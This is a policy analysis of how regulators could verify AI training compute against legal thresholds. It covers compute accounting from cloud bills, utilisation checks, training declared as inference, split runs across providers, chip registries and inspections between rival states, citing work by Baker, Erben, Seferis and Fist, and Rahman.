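| Undeclared runs | Compute accounting | Known data centres did no large jobs beyond those they declared |
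| Undeclared runs | Data-centre detection | Nobody has a large cluster that inspectors don't know about |

Someone hiding a run will exploit whichever check is most likely to miss it, so Baker and colleagues argue that the system is only about as reliable as its weakest part. A government could audit every declared run perfectly and still miss one in an unknown data centre. A developer might also hide 6 × 10^25 FLOP by misdescribing a declared run and another 6 × 10^25 in an undeclared cluster, so that neither check finds a violation of a 10^26 threshold. Baker and colleagues suggest halving the threshold for each check to guard against this.

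Erben and colleagues make the same division for the EU's AI Act. To check a declared run, they would compare the developer's hardware-based and architecture-based estimates, and perhaps add a third based on electricity use. Because honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, Erben and colleagues treat only a difference of more than a factor of ten as evidence that a developer has broken the rules. If the estimates differ by a factor of between two and ten, the regulator would have to ask for the numbers behind each one. A dishonest developer could also make its estimates agree, since it supplies the inputs to all of them.

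Another proposal is for regulators to estimate a model's training compute from its test scores. This would need no secret information, but good training data can make a small model score as well as a larger one, so the method seems useful mainly for choosing which developers to question.

To find undeclared runs, Erben and colleagues would start with a list of large cloud customers and a map of large clusters. Chip sellers could add to the map by disclosing big sales. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts but may miss smaller ones. The servers in the earlier example of a 10^26 FLOP run drew about 41 megawatts, so satellites should find the site if all the chips are in one place. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that as dangerous models come to need less compute, the search for hidden sites will be the first part of enforcement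 to fail.

### Reconciling the records of one run

Suppose a developer trained a model on the 32,500 H100s from the earlier example and reports that the training used 8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the 10^26 threshold in the US state laws.

A chip registry shows that the H100s reached the data centre a year ago. At peak speed, they could have carried out about 10^27 operations since then, so the registry rules out very little. The provider's bill for 70 million chip-hours is much more useful because it lowers the ceiling to 2.5 × 10^26 operations. *Governing Through the Cloud* calls this kind of calculation compute accounting, and points out that a customer's total compute is an upper limit on any single run, even if the provider does not know what the customer was doing.

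At 30% to 50% utilisation, 70 million chip-hours amount to about 7.5 × 10^25 to 1.25 × 10^26 FLOP. The developer's figure implies 32% utilisation and the threshold implies 40%, both ordinary for a large run, so the hours alone can't show whether the model crossed the threshold. They could still reveal a larger understatement. If the developer had reported 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, the implied utilisation would have been only 10%, well below the 20% to 60% that Erben and colleagues consider typical for language models.

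A log of every job on those chips would settle the question if it recorded each job's start and end times, the number of chips, their utilisation and the model it contributed to. The provider may be able to supply the utilisation from the chips' readings, but only the developer knows which model each job was for.

If the readings show that the chips averaged 43% utilization over the 90 days, they would have carried out about 1.07 × 10^26 operations. That is 2.7 × 10^25 more than the developer reported, or about 18 million chip-hours. The developer might say that it spent that time on failed experiments, in which case its figure could be correct. If it spent the time on reinforcement learning for the same model, the total would be above the threshold.

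Baker and colleagues, like Shavit, would have inspectors repeat randomly chosen parts of the training on trusted chips. Inspectors can learn from the speed of the repeat as well as its result. If the developer claimed that the run took all 90 days at 32% utilisation, but the same code reached 43% in the inspector's test, the run should have finished in 67 days, leaving 23 days in which the chips could have done something else.

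Baker and colleagues say that signs of undeclared work include an unnecessarily slow job, higher power use than the job needs, and unexpected patterns in the chips' power or other physical readings. However, they consider predicting the best utilisation of a large cluster an open research problem. A test on a few servers will also tend to run more efficiently than a job on 32,500 chips, because chips in the larger job spend more time waiting for one another. A gap between 32% and 43% could therefore arise without any undeclared work.

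A forecast filed before training would make the log harder to adjust afterwards. Erben and colleagues recommend that developers notify the regulator when they commit chips to a run, usually between a few days and two weeks before it starts. By then a developer knows the cluster, the number format, the expected utilisation, and the shortest and longest time the run might take. If it forecast 42% utilisation and later claimed 32%, the regulator would have reason to ask why the figure had dropped.

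Reports would be harder to reconcile for the largest developers. Epoch AI's central estimate is that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, which would provide almost 3.8 billion chip-hours over 90 days. The example run would use less than 2% of that. A regulator that compared OpenAI's total hours with its declared runs would learn almost nothing about any one model, so providers would have to report each large cluster or job separately. Company totals would be more useful for a smaller developer that could afford only one or two big runs a year.

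### Developers with their own data centres

When Google trains a Gemini model on its own TPUs, the developer's report and the data centre's report come from the same company. Erben and colleagues accept that provider records may be less valuable in such cases. A regulator could still demand them, and a company that misreported its compute would then have to keep false records consistent across two departments.

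Other companies do have some of the evidence. Meta buys many of its chips from Nvidia, so Nvidia's sales records are an independent check on how many Meta owns. Google designs its own chips, but Broadcom and TSMC should know roughly how many they have supplied. The local electricity company also knows how much power a site has used. Its records would expose the owner of the servers in the example if it falsely said they had been idle for most of the 90 days, but not if it admitted the chips were busy and lied about what they were doing.

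To detect a hidden training run, a regulator would need its own sensors at the site or help from employees. Baker and colleagues regard whistleblower programmes and staff interviews as the quickest measures to introduce, because they need no new technology. Whether these measures work depends on how many people know about the hidden run and how loyal they are to the company. Many engineers work on a large training run, but only two or three people might be involved in a decision to record some of its computing hours under another project.

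### Training declared as inference

A developer could also declare all its chip-hours and describe some of the training as inference. The total would match the provider's bill perfectly.

*Governing Through the Cloud* suggests having customers tell the provider what each large job is for. The provider would compare the answer with an automatic classification of the job and follow up when it was unsure. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier could do part of this, since it correctly labelled 98% of readings on small machines. Classifiers in 2024 typically had an error rate of about 5%, which *Governing Through the Cloud* warned might be too high if every false alarm were reported to the regulator.

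Business records would provide a separate test. If the 32,500 H100s had been running a model with 70 billion parameters at 10% utilisation, they would have processed about two trillion tokens a day. A company selling that much output should have customers, invoices and a lot of internet traffic. The test is weaker if the developer says that its own staff or AI agents used the tokens, because there would be no invoices and much less external traffic.

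Reinforcement learning makes the boundary between training and inference unclear even for an honest developer, because a model generates its practice attempts through inference. A provider might correctly classify most of such a job as inference when the developer should count all of it as training. A regulator would therefore have to ask whether customers received the output or the developer used it to change a model.

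### Providers in other countries

About three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe, according to Erben and colleagues. The European Commission would therefore need help from other governments to compel many of the providers that host training runs for models sold in the EU.

They suggest a voluntary alternative in which developers ask their cloud providers for usage records and submit them as proof of compliance. This seems practical because the developer is already subject to the AI Act, wherever it trains the model. The provider should send the records directly to the Commission, or sign them, so that the developer can't change them. The provider could refuse, however, which would make an honest developer look suspicious. Developers might avoid that problem by including a right to these records in their contracts.

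A voluntary scheme would do little about a developer that never contacts the Commission. It would also be only as reliable as the provider, which might be a state-owned company in a country that wants its developers to succeed.

### Split runs

Splitting a run is not suspicious in itself. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) give OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 as examples of models trained across several data centres. They expect the practice to spread because it is difficult to get enough electricity for a frontier run in one place. But if two unrelated providers each host half of a run, a regulator has to know that the two halves are parts of the same run.

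Newer methods let groups of chips train one model while working separately for longer and exchanging far less data, often about 500 times less. Kryś and colleagues think this makes it much more feasible to split a training run to avoid oversight, though they don't know how likely developers are to try. They also think splitting a run this way will be hard to detect unless providers share information, and that work on customer identification is moving too slowly.

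The same methods allow volunteers to train a model together over the internet. Kryś and colleagues call this decentralised training, to distinguish it from distributed training, which one organisation coordinates across several sites. No project was fully decentralised when they wrote in 2025. If a fully decentralised project succeeded, there might be no developer to report it, and each volunteer's hardware could be too small for any provider rule to cover.

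*Governing Through the Cloud* expects the incentive to split runs to grow as frontier models become more valuable. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, conclude that regulators could probably catch developers that divide or disguise their work to avoid oversight. They assume that:

- fewer than ten cloud providers can host a frontier training run
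- providers record each large job's chip-hours, network traffic and chip activity
- providers know who their customers are
- providers report large jobs to one another or to a central body
- the developer wants to finish training within about 18 months

Under these assumptions, a central body could look for jobs at different providers that might belong to one training run. Seferis and Fist would count this check as a success even if some developers evaded it, as long as evasion made training take three years or more, because the model would be out of date by the time it was finished.

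Seferis and Fist support this by working through possible scenarios, so the conclusion depends heavily on their assumptions. One is a limit of ten providers, which may not hold for long, because Anthropic alone has at least half a dozen suppliers of computing, including two smaller cloud companies. Seferis and Fist say the exact number isn't important. The assumption about reporting matters much more. They acknowledge that such reporting exists only in part, and that the main difficulty would be getting the United States, the EU and China to cooperate.

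Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, considers a developer that owns its hardware and spreads it over many small sites, so that no cloud provider has any records. Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which researches the risks of advanced AI. The study uses a computer model of a future treaty, much stricter than any current law, under which owners must register any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s.

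According to the model, a developer could exceed 10^25 FLOP with about $31 million of hardware, and 10^26 with about $3.8 billion, while keeping every site below the registration limit. The 10^25 run would cost about three times as much as training in one place. Rahman estimates that the 10^26 run would produce an AI model only as good as one trained normally with about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which would be well behind the frontier.

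The low cost for 10^25 also depends on training for about two years, which makes sense only if a treaty has slowed AI progress for everyone. Rahman calculates that, at the current pace, it isn't worth training for more than about four and a half months, because a rival could start later with better methods and still finish ahead. To reach 10^25 in that time, the developer would need more than five times as much hardware, costing at least $160 million.

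Nobody has trained a model this way at close to these scales. The largest published run using the methods in Rahman's model took 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about one two-hundredth of 10^26, and the experiments behind the main efficiency estimates trained at most 16 copies of a model in parallel. Rahman is confident that distributed training can pass existing thresholds but much less sure of the exact costs, especially above 10^26 FLOP.

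Seferis and Fist sound far more optimistic than Rahman, but their findings are compatible. Reports from cloud providers could catch a developer that divides a run between cloud companies. Those reports would not help with a developer that trains entirely on its own scattered hardware, so in that case the regulator would depend on records of who bought the chips.

Rahman therefore recommends a chip registry with location checks, rewards for whistleblowers and inspections at short notice. Owners would also have to register clusters with a lot of memory, not just those with high computing speed, because memory limits the size of the model each site can train. In the computer model, this rule raises the cost of an illicit 10^25 run by about half and requires roughly five times as many sites to train an AI model of the same quality. Each extra site requires more purchases and staff, which creates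 more chances for someone to notice. Rahman rejects limits on internet speed, which would burden everyone else, and considers monitoring of internet traffic too easy to evade.

These measures would take time to work. Some chips already in use can't report their location, and a developer could combine these with newer, registered ones.

### Three ways to combine the reports

A government could rely on audited reports from developers, match developers' reports with cloud providers' reports, or match both with a chip registry. Each option would cost more than the one before it and give the government more information about companies.

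| | Developer reports with audits | Developer and provider reports, matched | Both, matched to a chip registry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main cost | Auditors' time at each developer | Provider reports and staff to compare them | Tracking millions of chips and their resales |
| Who learns what | The auditor sees training logs and perhaps code | The regulator sees how much compute each large customer uses | The regulator also sees who owns the chips and where they are |
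| What it can catch | Errors and false descriptions in declared runs | Large understatements, and cloud customers that never reported | Owners of large clusters that never reported |
| What it can miss | Any developer that doesn't report | Training on a company's own hardware, unless the rules cover internal use | Misdescribed work on registered chips, and older chips missing from the registry |

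Audits would protect trade secrets best, at least from the government. The auditor could examine the job log at the developer's offices and tell the regulator only whether the compute figure was correct. Illinois will require audits from 2028, though apparently not of the compute figure. But the auditor would depend on records from the developer, which would probably also pay for the audit. If the auditor could request the cloud provider's bill, it could check those records against an independent source without the government receiving the bill.

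Matching reports would give the regulator that evidence for every large customer, and need not require much paperwork. If thirty developers each used five providers, the providers would file 150 reports per reporting period. Each report could list the customer's identity and, for each large cluster, the types of chip, the chip-hours and the average utilisation. Providers already have most of this information for billing, though not all of them record utilisation.

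Seferis and Fist suggest that providers could identify each customer by a code instead of a name. The code would have to be the same at every provider for the regulator to add up a customer's hours. Codes would hide smaller customers' identities fairly well, but there are so few customers at the frontier that officials could probably guess which code belonged to OpenAI.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) goes further by proposing that regulators inspect providers' customer records, usage logs and system settings. Inspections would help catch providers that file false reports to protect valuable customers. They would also reveal much more than reports do about customers who had done nothing wrong, so regulators might do better to inspect a few providers at random than to collect every provider's logs.

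A chip registry would be useful mainly for showing which owners of large clusters haven't reported anything, including those that train on their own hardware. It would add very little to the check on a declared run. In the worked example, the registry data were consistent with any amount of compute up to 10^27 FLOP. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could check random samples of chips, from the factory until their destruction, and exempt people who own only a few. This would keep costs down, though somebody would still have to record every large sale and resale.

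Companies might object less to disclosing which chips they own than to disclosing their training runs. Baker and colleagues consider records of ownership less sensitive than records of use, which in their scheme would include the models themselves. An enemy could use a list of data centres to choose targets, but Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

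### Inspections between rival states

All three designs assume that the government wants to know the truth. In an agreement between the United States and China, each side would suspect the other's government of helping its developers cheat. Neither would trust reports from the other's cloud providers or auditors, so inspectors would have to gather evidence themselves.

Visits would let inspectors count chips, look for undeclared equipment and install their own instruments. Rahman cites the precedent of short-notice inspections, which the United States and Russia carried out at each other's nuclear sites up to 18 times a year. Inspectors in AI data centres would be close to valuable secrets, so the host country would probably accompany them everywhere, as in nuclear inspections.

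The host would also worry that monitoring devices contained hidden tools for spying or sabotage. Baker and colleagues propose that both countries agree on a simple, public design, take apart a random sample to look for additions, and limit what the other devices can transmit. To check a declared run, the inspecting country could provide chips it trusts, while the host controlled every connection out of the building. The developer could then load its model and training records onto the machines, and only a short answer, such as "pass" or "fail", would leave the building.

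The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) describes a similar combination of special monitoring hardware and a data centre that both sides have verified. It concludes that countries could have such a system within a few years if they made a serious effort. Baker and colleagues are more cautious, because many of the devices don't exist yet and nobody has tested them against a government determined to cheat.

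Measurements from outside the chips would also leave some room for cheating. If inspectors could account for only 90% of the work at a site with 220,000 GPUs, like Colossus 1, the other 10% would equal the work of 22,000 GPUs. At the speed of H100s and 40% utilisation, those GPUs could do 10^26 operations in about four and a half months.
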